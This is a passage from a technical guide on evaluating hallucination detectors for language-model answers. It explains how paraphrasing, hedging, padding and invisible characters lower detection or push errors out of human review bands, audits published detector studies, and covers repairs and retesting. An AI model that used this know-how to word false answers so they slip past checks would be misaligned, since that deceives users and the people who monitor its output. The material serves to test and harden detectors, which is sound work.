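**Score distributions.** For each technique, a tester should plot the scores of hallucinated and faithful answers in both the original and the altered wording, and mark the threshold. If there is no room for plots, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each group are a reasonable substitute, though they can hide a double peak like the one in Yamada and Arase's results. The standardised shifts should appear beside the plots or percentiles.

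If the scores are meant as probabilities, a calibration table should give the number of answers in each score range, how many of them are hallucinated, and their average score. Readers can then calculate confidence intervals or adjust the results to another base rate. Liu, Xue and colleagues leave score ranges with fewer than 25 answers out of their calibration plots. In a published table, merging small ranges is better because it keeps every answer.

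**Movement out of human review.** Many companies block answers with high scores, pass those with low scores and send the ones between to a person. A technique can move an error out of this review band without the reviewers noticing. Suppose the paraphrase example with 200 errors has a review band from 0.5 to 0.8:

| Original wording | Blocked after paraphrase | Reviewed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
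| Blocked | 76 | 40 | 14 | 130 |
| Reviewed | 4 | 14 | 22 | 40 |
| Passed | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 60 | 60 | 200 |

Paraphrasing moves 22 of the 40 errors in the review band (55%) into the group that passes without a check. Yet reviewers see 60 errors instead of 40, because errors that used to score above the band now fall into it. They might think the system is working better, although twice as many errors now reach users. The same table for faithful answers would show how much extra work the technique creates.

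Having people review low-confidence verdicts helps little if a detector is confident when it is wrong. In Liu, Xue and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence was at least 0.9 for 88% of its verdicts, which included 69% of its mistakes. Reviewers who checked every verdict below 0.9 would check 12% of the verdicts and find 31% of the mistakes. With Cloudflare's decision model clef, they would find about 90% of the mistakes but would have to check about 75% of the verdicts.

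## Comparing detectors and judging a published table

Even when two detectors each have a detection rate for every technique, the choice of average can decide which one looks better. Suppose detectors A and B have the same false-alarm rate, and a tester runs both on the same 1,000 errors:

| | Errors | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 800 | 90% | 80% |
| Hedging | 100 | 50% | 75% |
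| Padding | 100 | 40% | 70% |
| All errors pooled | 1,000 | 81% | 78.5% |
| Equal-weight average | – | 60% | 75% |
| Worst technique | – | 40% | 70% |

A leads when the tester pools the errors, because 800 of the 1,000 are paraphrased. B leads by 15 points when each technique counts equally, and by 30 points on the worst technique.

### Which average to use

The pooled rate predicts performance in use only if the tester sampled the errors from real answers. A constructed test suite may contain 800 paraphrases only because they were easy to generate. The equal-weight average suits a general comparison when nobody knows how common each technique will be. The rate on the worst technique matters most if people are trying to evade the detector, since they will use whichever technique works best.

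A company that knows its traffic can weight the techniques by how often it expects each one. If 60% of its errors are paraphrased, 30% hedged and 10% padded, A catches 73% and B 77.5%. If hedged and padded errors are equally common, A catches more than B only when paraphrases make up more than 73% of errors. The weights should be shares of *hallucinated* answers, not of all answers, because models' hedged answers are wrong more often than their unhedged ones. For an average false-alarm rate, the weights should be shares of faithful answers instead.

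The worst rate also depends partly on chance. If a detector's true detection rate were 70% for each of seven techniques, and each technique had 100 separate test cases, the lowest of the seven observed rates would average about 64%. The lowest rate tends to fall as more techniques are added, so worst rates are comparable only between detectors tested on the same techniques.

In a fully matched suite, every technique has the same number of errors, so the pooled and equal-weight averages are equal. They differ when testers discard more examples for some techniques than for others. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark of security filters for language models, reports both averages and treats a large gap between them as a reason to examine the individual datasets.

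In OpenHalDet, the ranking of detector families depends on how the datasets are weighted. For the averages already given for one small Llama model, Li and colleagues weight all 17 datasets equally, which puts detectors that use token probabilities first (66.5) and those that use activations last (65.9). But eight of the 17 datasets test question answering, where the activation-based detectors had the lowest average. If each of the benchmark's eight kinds of task counts equally, the activation-based detectors come first (65.2), followed by those that use token probabilities (64.2) and those that use text alone (64.0). These gaps are too small to show that any family is better.

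The choice of weighting often makes little difference to the ranking. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of 40 models that analyse DNA, has 100 tasks in 13 categories, and 30 of the tasks belong to one category. Weighting by task and weighting by category still gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.988.

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two formulas. One calculates F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall across classes, then calculates F1 from those averages. In one example, changing a classifier's predictions raised one version from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowered the other from 0.49 to 0.48. A table of plain detection rates and counts avoids this ambiguity.

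### The same false-alarm cap

Detectors A and B were comparable because they had the same false-alarm rate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compare AI-text detectors in this way by setting each one's threshold to meet a "policy cap", the highest false-alarm rate a decision-maker will accept. The detectors' miss rates can then be compared, even if their scores mean different things. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* says institutions should also check whether the resulting miss rate is acceptable, since the best detector under a cap may still miss too much.

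Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages and the same number from each of four language models. These are the miss rates for passages by Claude Opus 4:

| Detector | 0.5% cap | 1% cap | 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| OriginalityAI | 23.0% | 13.7% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | Over 99% | Over 99% | 96.8% |

GPTZero beats OriginalityAI at the 1% false-positive cap but does worse at the other two. It flagged about 14 human passages (0.7%) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those passages apparently scored as high as nearly all the AI passages, so a threshold strict enough to meet a 0.5% cap flagged nothing.

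Testing a very strict cap on false alarms requires a very large sample. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but a single false alarm in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, and three of the four detectors had one. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%. They also seem to have set the thresholds on the same human-written passages they used to report false alarms, so the rates on new passages would probably differ more from the caps.

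Holding detectors to the same maximum false-alarm rate on unaltered text doesn't fix their false-alarm rates on reworded text. Jabarian and Imas used a program called StealthGPT to rewrite the AI passages to look more human. On novel excerpts by Claude Opus 4, GPTZero's miss rate rose from 3% to 77%, OriginalityAI's rose from 0.2% to 3%, and Pangram's stayed at zero. They rewrote only the AI passages, so the effect of rewriting on false alarms is unknown.

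### The same examples and the same information

A comparison should test both detectors on the same answers, including any that one of them can't score. OriginalityAI returned an error for some passages under 50 words, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of their comparison on short texts. Scoring it only on the passages it could process might have made it look better than it was. If such answers will come up in use, a tester can count each one the detector can't score as a miss and report how many there were.

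Testers also need a rule for scoring verdicts that fall between yes and no. Epoch AI compares AI-text detectors at their default settings, and two of them sometimes return "Mixed", which Epoch AI counts as a failure to detect when the passage is AI-written. A tester whose LLM judge can answer "partly supported" has to make a similar choice and apply it to every detector.

Li and colleagues designed OpenHalDet's protocol to keep test conditions as similar as possible across detectors. For each question, a language model writes one main answer and five further samples. The program caches these, along with token probabilities and activations. Each detector scores the same main answer, using only the stored information that its access level permits. GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with reference answers and labels it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The benchmark leaves out abstentions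 and divides the remaining answers into training, validation and test sets with the same proportion of hallucinations.

The three access levels (text, probabilities and activations) don't capture every advantage. Several of the activation-based detectors learn from labelled answers in the same dataset on which the researchers test them, while none of the detectors at the other two levels has any training. A comparison of access levels is therefore partly a comparison of trained and untrained methods. A full statement of what a detector may see should cover:

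- the question, the source and any reference answer;
- extra samples, token probabilities or activations;
- labelled examples from the test dataset or similar ones.

Running time belongs in the comparison too. On the same hardware, Li and colleagues needed 4.5 seconds to score up to 100 answers by perplexity and 441 seconds with the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, mostly because of the extra samples SelfCheckGPT needs. SAR also needs five extra samples, but their table lists only 5.1 seconds for it, so that figure probably leaves out the time spent generating them.

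OpenHalDet's AUROCs also need some caution because the paper uses the test set to choose the direction of each detector's scores. A detector that ranked answers backwards would therefore appear to work, and no AUROC in the main tables is below 50. This choice also inflates the AUROCs of weak detectors on small datasets. On the 33 test answers from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, random scores would give an average AUROC of about 59 instead of 50.

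### Auditing the PHANTOM study

*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how much a reader can check using only published tables. It uses PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about US company filings. For each of 454 questions, the researchers had a generator attempt nine kinds of hallucinated answer. They then verified separately whether each answer was hallucinated and ran an LLM-based detector on the results.

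| Error type | Verified errors, of about 454 attempts | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM's original style of error | 301 (66%) | 46.8% |
| Reasoning error | 400 (88%) | 38.2% |
| Instruction drift | 396 (87%) | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 454 (100%) | 26.4% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 453 (almost 100%) | 23.6% |
| Wrong entity | 357 (79%) | 17.6% |
| Wrong time or date | 441 (97%) | 11.1% |
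| Wrong number | 400 (88%) | 6.8% |
| Regulatory error | 452 (almost 100%) | 5.3% |

The differences in miss rate are too large to be chance. The 95% interval is 41% to 52% for the highest rate and 4% to 8% for the lowest. But all nine categories are error types, not techniques, so the table doesn't show which wordings hide an error.

The detector caught about 160 of the 301 verified errors in the hardest category, or 53%. Dividing by all 454 attempts would give 35%, but that would count the 153 answers without a verified error as misses. Chen, Zhu and Wang rightly divide by the number of verified errors and warn readers about the difference.

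The original detector was 80.2% accurate. A later two-stage detector, with a new prompt that first asks whether the answer is hallucinated and only then asks for the error type, reached 95.6%. Of the 4,085 usable answers, 3,654 were hallucinated, so a baseline that flagged every answer would be 89.4% accurate, which is higher than the original detector and 6.2 points below the two-stage one.

Accuracy is unfair to the original detector, though, because a program that flags everything has a false-alarm rate of 100%, while the detector's is about 3%. The miss rates in the table add up to about 797 missed errors, or 22% of the errors. An accuracy of 80.2% means about 809 mistakes in total, so about 12 of the 431 faithful answers were false alarms.

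For the two-stage detector, 95.6% accuracy means 181 mistakes. On its own, that figure would allow any false-alarm rate from 0% to 42%. A separate table lists how often the detector assigned each error type, for a total of 3,509 flagged answers. If this total includes faithful answers, then

3,654 − misses + false alarms = 3,509, and misses + false alarms = 181,

which gives 163 misses and 18 false alarms (4%). If the total covers only hallucinated answers, there were 145 misses and 36 false alarms (8%). Either way, the detector caught about 96% of the errors, a large improvement on 78%. A published false-alarm rate would have made this reconstruction unnecessary.

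According to Chen, Zhu and Wang, the two-stage detector judges an answer against the question, the source and the *correct answer*. The correct answer isn't available in ordinary use, and comparing two short answers is much easier than checking one against a long financial filing, so 95.6% is a poor prediction of the detector's performance in use. If only the two-stage detector had the correct answer, the improvement may also come from that extra information and not from the two stages.

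The researchers also designed the new prompt after studying the original detector's failures on these answers, and then tested it on the same answers. They recommend validating the improvements on held-out data.

The tables contradict each other. A table comparing the two detectors gives the original one 100% accuracy on errors of time, but the miss rate of 11.1% means it missed about 49 of them. For unsupported inferences, the tables imply conflicting detection rates of 89.6% and 73.6%. Different denominators can't explain this gap, because all 454 attempts produced verified errors. The improvements for individual categories are therefore unreliable until someone corrects the tables.

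The comparison also omits PHANTOM's original style of error. The published figures for the other eight categories account for 131 of the two-stage detector's 181 mistakes. The remaining 50 imply an accuracy of about 89% in the omitted category, the lowest of the nine.

Chen, Zhu and Wang also examined 15,443 pairs of answers from the original benchmark. Hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while at least half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. A program that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch every hallucination and be at least 75% accurate without reading the source, so a high score on these pairs is weak evidence that a detector can check facts.

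Among the newly generated answers, the faithful ones are attempts that failed to produce an error. Of these 431 answers, 249 come from two categories and none comes from unsupported inference, so the study can't provide a false-alarm rate for every category.

The researchers report that, within seven of the nine categories, the original detector was more likely to miss an answer that differed more from the correct one or shared fewer phrases with the source. Only five of the results in their table remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Wrong numbers and entities were usually small edits, and the detector caught most of them. The PHANTOM-style errors and reasoning hallucinations were longer and had less in common with the correct answer.

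This fits the idea that heavy rewording or added text can hide an error. But nobody kept the error the same while varying the wording, so the answers that changed more may also have contained different errors. Testing each error in both lightly and heavily altered answers would separate the two explanations.

### Reading the tool-receipts table

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tested detectors on AI agents, which use tools such as an email search and then report the results. Basu's system, NabaOS, keeps a signed record (a "receipt") of every tool call and compares the agent's claims with it. The March 2026 study gives detection rates for four methods and six error types:

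| Error type | NabaOS | Trained classifier | Asking twice | Pattern matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% | 65% | 38% | 20% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% | 52% | 45% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% | 41% | 30% |
| Inference stated as fact | 82.3% | 72% | 55% | 15% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% | 60% | 35% | 25% |
| Invented source | 78.4% | 58% | 48% | 12% |

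NabaOS leads in every row, but it has information that the others lack. A text classifier has to infer from the text whether an agent searched the inbox, whereas NabaOS can check the record of tool calls. The result supports keeping such records more than any particular way of analysing text.

The table needs to give the counts behind its detection rates. The benchmark contains 200 examples of each error type, so a rate based on one verdict per example should be a multiple of 0.5%, and none of NabaOS's six rates is. They may be averages over several runs or over several claims per answer, but a reader can't tell which.

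The overall rates don't match the table's rates for each error type either. With equal numbers of each error type, the overall rate should equal the average of the individual rates. NabaOS's six rates average 87%, but its headline rate is 91%. Pattern matching averages 24.5%, but its headline rate is 35%. Only the method of asking twice has the same average and headline rate, 45%.

Confidence intervals would show which gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. If each rate comes from 200 answers, the 95% intervals for inferences stated as facts are about 76% to 87% for NabaOS and 65% to 78% for the trained classifier. These overlap slightly, and a paired comparison on the same answers would be more precise. The other five gaps between these two methods are at least 16 points.

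Basu reports false alarms only as overall rates on 600 faithful answers: 4% for NabaOS, 8% for pattern matching, 10% for the trained classifier and 12% for asking twice. NabaOS has both the highest detection rate and the lowest false-alarm rate, so differences in strictness can't explain its lead. Strictness does matter when comparing asking twice with a fifth method, which checks each claim against the tool's output by text similarity. The fifth method caught 52% of errors with 18% false alarms, while asking twice caught 45% with 12%. Without a common cap on false alarms, we can't tell which is better.

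A breakdown by language comes closer to testing techniques. Basu translated the requests and answers but kept the underlying tool data the same. NabaOS's detection rate ranged only from 88.7% in Chinese to 92.8% in English, while the trained classifier's ranged from 55.1% to 72.4%. NabaOS's narrower range is consistent with a detector that relies mainly on records rather than wording, although translation can introduce other changes.

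### A reporting template

A published table should give readers enough information to do these checks without reconstruction. It needs a description of the test and one row per technique. Here is an example with invented numbers, which extend the earlier paraphrase example:

- **Detector:** an LLM judge, with its exact model version and prompt. It sees the question, source and answer, but no reference answer or extra samples.
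- **Threshold:** fixed in advance for 5% false alarms on 1,000 separate faithful answers.
- **Cases:** 250 attempted and 200 kept, with verified false and faithful versions for every technique and the same mix of error types.

| Technique | Cases that failed verification | Detection rate | Lost / gained | Change in points | False-alarm rate | Detection, threshold reset to 5% false alarms | Caught in all five versions |
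|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 170/200 = 85% (79–89) | – | – | 10/200 = 5% (3–9) | 85% | – |
| Paraphrase | 12 | 140/200 = 70% (63–76) | 36 / 6 | −15 (−21 to −9) | 24/200 = 12% (8–17) | 56% | 47% |
| Hedging | 35 | 180/200 = 90% (85–93) | 4 / 14 | +5 (+1 to +9) | 52/200 = 26% (20–32) | 62% | 81% |
| Padding | 8 | 116/200 = 58% (51–65) | 56 / 2 | −27 (−33 to −21) | 2/200 = 1% (0–4) | 80% | 34% |
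| Bullet points | 3 | 168/200 = 84% (78–88) | 5 / 3 | −1 (−4 to +2) | 10/200 = 5% (3–9) | 84% | 79% |

The brackets contain 95% intervals. "Lost" errors are those the detector caught only in the original wording, and "gained" errors are those it caught only after the change. Some cases failed verification for more than one technique, so the failures add up to more than the 50 discarded cases. Score distributions and any calibration results can go in a separate table.

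In this example, the higher detection rate for hedged answers comes with a higher false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show that hedging helps. Padding lowers the detection rate most, but a new threshold would recover most of the loss if the company knows which answers are padded. The four altered versions have an average detection rate of 75.5%, whether pooled or weighted equally. A company whose editing program turns every answer into bullet points should expect to detect about 84% of errors, while one facing people who can try five padded versions of the same error should plan for 34%.

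To compare a second detector, the tester fills in the same table for the same 200 cases and also records, for each technique, how many errors only one of the two detectors caught.

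## Making a detector more robust and testing it again

A per-technique table shows where a detector fails and often hints at the cause, which determines the repair to try first.

| Result in the table | Likely fault | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| A new threshold restores detection | The technique moves all scores in the same direction | A separate threshold, if the company can tell which answers are altered |
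| Invisible characters or extra spaces change the scores | The detector reads characters that people can't see | Text normalisation |
| Paraphrasing lowers detection even with a new threshold | The detector relies on wording | Consistency training |
| Hedging raises detection and false alarms together | The detector treats tone as a sign of error | Training on matched pairs |
| More padding means lower detection | True sentences dilute the false one | Splitting answers into claims |
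| Detection is low in every wording, including the original | The detector lacks the facts it needs | Independent evidence |

Consistency training and matched pairs require access to the detector's weights. A company that uses a closed model as its judge can usually make only the other repairs.

### Normalising the text

Text normalisation converts an answer to a standard form before the detector processes it. This should help because two answers can look identical but contain different characters, such as a Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а".

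In a study of AI-text detection, Shill and Nandi normalised text by deleting invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs, converting the text to the standard Unicode form NFKC, and collapsing repeated spaces. This exactly restored 97% of the documents with invisible characters. The detector that had flagged 98% of the human documents with such characters flagged only 1% after normalisation, at the same threshold. Every detector regained at least 86% of its original detection rate on text with look-alike letters and at least 90% on text with extra spaces. Normalisation did not undo synonym substitution, because no rule can recover the original word.

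Normalisation can also change text that needed no correction. Unicode's full list of look-alikes reversed 98% of the substitutions, compared with 62% for the short table. But it changed 15% of unaltered documents, against the short table's 3%, and raised false alarms for four of the nine detectors.

Restoring altered characters should help hallucination detectors too, but it carries an extra risk for them because it can change numbers. NFKC normalization turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so "10² patients" becomes "102 patients" and a faithful answer becomes false. Developers should therefore exempt superscripts and fractions.

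Paraphrasing every answer into one style before scoring it is even riskier. When Shill and Nandi tried this, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 because the paraphraser erased the signs of authorship. Factual errors might survive paraphrasing better than those signs, but the paraphraser could also correct them or add new ones.

### Training for the same verdict in every wording

Consistency training teaches a checker to give the same verdict when only the wording changes. Lin and colleagues did this in June 2026 with their Consistency-Constrained Hallucination Detector (CCHD):

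1. A translation program translates each document and claim into French and back into English. The reworded copy keeps the original label.
2. The checker learns from the original examples in the usual way.
3. One limit restricts how far its verdicts on the original and the copy may differ.
4. A second limit restricts its error on the copy, measured against the true label.
5. Each limit has a multiplier, which sets the penalty for breaking it. The multiplier grows for as long as the checker breaks the limit.

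The first limit uses the Jeffreys divergence,

*J*(*p*, *q*) = ½[KL(*p*‖*q*) + KL(*q*‖*p*)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of support for the original and the copy, this simplifies to

*J* = ½(*p* − *q*)[log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − log(*q*/(1 − *q*))].

Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85 give a divergence of about 0.01, while 0.90 and 0.60 give 0.27. The second limit is necessary because a checker that always output 0.5 would have a divergence of 0 but be useless.

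After each training step, the program adds 0.001 × (measured value − tolerance) to the multiplier, which can't go below 0. A multiplier therefore shrinks only when the measured value is below the tolerance. Lin and colleagues set every tolerance to 0, and neither measured value can be negative, so their multipliers could never shrink. The tolerances were also meant to allow for some bad translations, which they can't do when set to 0.

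These are the average F1 scores on 11 fact-checking tasks:

| Checker | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| CCHD | 79.73 |
| CCHD with only the limit on differing verdicts | 78.43 |
| CCHD with only the true-label limit | 77.38 |
| CCHD with both limits but fixed multipliers | 77.29 |
| FactCG, the best earlier checker | 78.47 |

CCHD leads FactCG by 1.26 points, and nearly half of that lead comes from one task, news summaries from CNN. The lead also depends on the translation language. CCHD's average was 78.86 with Chinese instead of French, and 78.36 with Spanish, which is slightly below FactCG's. Lin and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

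All 11 tasks are ordinary benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that CCHD is robust to altered answers. Testing that would require scoring matched paraphrases before and after the training. The training copies also reword the source document, whereas in actual use only the answer changes.

Consistency training can fail when rewording changes the meaning. If back-translation turns "up to 420 patients" into "420 patients", the training pushes the checker to ignore the difference.

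### Training on matched pairs

A checker also has to notice small changes that alter the facts, such as 240 becoming 420. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, train a checker on two kinds of pair in *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*. One kind contains two wordings of the same example. The other, called a hard negative, contains two claims about the same document, only one of which the document supports. Because the claims share a document, the checker can't tell them apart by topic.

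The first stage trains the encoder, the part of the checker that turns text into a list of numbers. Its loss is

max(0, *d*⁺ − *d*⁻ + 1.5),

where *d*⁺ is the distance between two wordings of one example and *d*⁻ is the distance between two opposing claims. (The paper defines *d* as a cosine, which has to mean cosine *distance* for the formula to work.) The loss reaches 0 only when the opposing claims are at least 1.5 further apart than the paraphrases. A small classifier then learns to give verdicts from the encoder's output.

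On the same 11 tasks, this method had an average F1 of 79.14 while using about 1% of some 16,700 labelled examples. Pairing examples at random gave 77.44, and adding paraphrases to the training data gave 77.34. About four fifths of the gain over random pairs came from the CNN task, and the average on the other ten rose by only 0.4 points. Again, none of the tasks tests altered answers.

The two papers differ on which language produces the best paraphrases. In the matched-pair study, Chinese did best, supposedly because it differs more from English and so gives more varied wording. For CCHD, French did best, supposedly because it is closer to English and preserves meaning. A mixture is the safer choice, since all three languages together beat any single one in the matched-pair study.

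Probes can benefit from the same principle. The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues benefited from training on questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. But it also trained on one more topic than its closest predecessor, so the added questions may not explain all of its lead under the shared role-play prompt.

Training on matched pairs of true and false answers can teach a detector new shortcuts. If the only errors in the pairs are swapped numbers, the detector may learn to look only for those. It may also learn how common errors are in its training data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) describes a model trained on PsiloQA, a dataset where 96% of the training examples contain hallucinations. The model flagged too much on question-answering data with fewer hallucinations. A matched training set in which half the answers are false could have a similar effect, so developers should set a new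 threshold after training.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Checking each claim separately should help against padding, because true claims can no longer raise the score of a false one. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) use a small language model to extract the claims and an NLI model to compare each one with up to 31 overlapping pieces of the source. A claim's score is the strongest support in any piece minus the strongest contradiction in any piece. The system flags the whole answer if any claim scores 0 or less.

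On news summaries, checking whole answers with the same NLI model caught 52% of the hallucinated ones, and 83% of its flags were right. Checking each claim separately caught 96% to 100%, depending on the model that extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of the flags were right. If half the summaries contained errors, the share of correct summaries flagged would have risen from about 10% to between 53% and 72%. Much of the gain may therefore come from flagging more summaries, whether or not they contain errors. The two methods also divide the source differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting answers into claims.

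The more claims an answer contains, the more likely a checker is to flag it wrongly, because the checker can make a mistake on each claim. If a checker wrongly flags 3% of true claims and these errors are independent, it will flag 26% of faithful answers that contain ten claims. Developers therefore need to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate for whole answers.

Splitting also depends on finding the right evidence for each claim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on rumours from Twitter. A language model judging whole rumours had an F1 of 0.564. Splitting the rumours raised this to 0.627 when the model received hand-picked evidence and the correct verdict for each part. With predicted verdicts, the F1 was 0.596. It fell to 0.434 when the researchers also replaced the hand-picked evidence for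 each part with all the evidence for the rumour.

Extraction can introduce errors. Oukelmoun and colleagues report false contradictions when a pronoun is separated from the name it refers to. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the opposite problem, in which claims are split too little and a model sometimes accepts a compound claim because the evidence supports part of it. The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that an answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true, because readers infer more than the words state.

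### Evidence that doesn't depend on wording

If a detector misses an error in every wording, it may need more information. A record of an agent's tool calls stays the same however the agent describes them, which helps explain the 91% detection rate of Basu's NabaOS. But if a tool returns wrong data, a wrong answer based on it will still match the record. NabaOS also stores only counts and selected facts, so it can miss a subtly misleading paraphrase of other content.

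Retrieved sources can play the same role for ordinary answers if the search finds the right passage. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives two examples in which the search found nothing relevant. The checker rejected a true answer in one and accepted a false answer in the other. Developers can reduce this risk by making "no evidence found" a separate result and sending those answers to a person.

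Better retrieval can improve detection without any change to the checking model. In a study of heart guidelines by Masimov and colleagues, the detector caught 42 of the 59 confirmed hallucinations when the researchers divided the guidelines into small passages. When they also restricted the search to the relevant guideline and section, it caught 47, and the share of flags that were right rose from 46.8% to 50.6%. About half the flags were still wrong, so better retrieval alone did not make the detector reliable.

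### The retest

After a repair, the tester should compare the old and repaired detectors on the same new cases:

1. Write cases from source documents and questions that nobody used during the repair.
2. Include the techniques that the repair targeted and some from groups that the developers never saw.
3. Apply every technique to both hallucinated and faithful answers, and keep the unaltered versions.
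4. Score everything at the old threshold.
5. Reset both detectors' thresholds to the same false-alarm rate, using separate unaltered faithful answers, and compare them again.

Testing the repaired detector at its old threshold first shows what would happen if a company installed it without changing its settings. Suppose detection of paraphrased errors rises from 70% to 82%, but false alarms on unaltered answers rise from 5% to 15%. If resetting the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5% also lowers detection to 71%, the repair has mostly made the detector flag more answers, including correct ones.

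Testing on new questions matters because detectors can learn to recognise the ones they were trained on. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and split them between training and test data in two ways. One split kept all the answers to a question together. The other assigned each answer at random, which put about 94% of the questions in both sets. On a set of search-engine questions, one detector's AUROC was 67.7 with the first split and 81.0 with the second. The set sizes were nearly the same under both splits, so a reader couldn't have spotted the problem from them.

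The retest should include errors that the old detector caught as well as errors it missed. The old detector's detection rate on its misses is 0% by definition, so if the retest used only those, almost any change would look like an improvement, and the test couldn't reveal errors that the old detector caught but the repaired one misses. If the tester used a search to find misses, they also have to rerun it on the repaired detector, because the saved examples target the old detector's weaknesses.

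### How tuning on one suite inflates its scores

Developers often change the detector, rerun the suite and keep the change if the score rises. Repeating this can raise the score by chance alone. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for an LLM judge, each with a true detection rate of 70%, on a suite of 200 errors. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 76% on average. The gain will be smaller if the prompts tend to miss the same errors, but either way the winning prompt will average 70% on new errors.

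Tuning can also make a detector rely on patterns specific to the test suite. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors, because hallucinated answers tended to be longer. If a suite has the same bias, a change that makes the detector more likely to flag long answers will raise its score without making it better at checking facts. The developers of the two-stage PHANTOM detector took a similar risk by testing their new prompt on the same answers that had led them to write it.

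A private held-out set reveals both problems. Someone outside the development team keeps the examples and reports only overall results for each technique. Here is an invented example, with every detector set to 5% false alarms:

| Test set | Detection before tuning | After tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development suite | 70% | 84% | 14 |
| Private set: same techniques, new questions | 68% | 73% | 5 |
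| Private set: new techniques, new questions | 66% | 67% | 1 |

Only 5 of the 14 points of improvement carry over to new questions, and almost none carry over to new techniques. The comparison needs the "before" column because a private set may be harder or easier than the development suite. Detecting a 5-point change can also take several hundred matched errors.

A private test set loses its value if developers keep choosing between versions by their results on it, even if they never see its examples. Testers should therefore run it only on versions that the company might release, and record every run.
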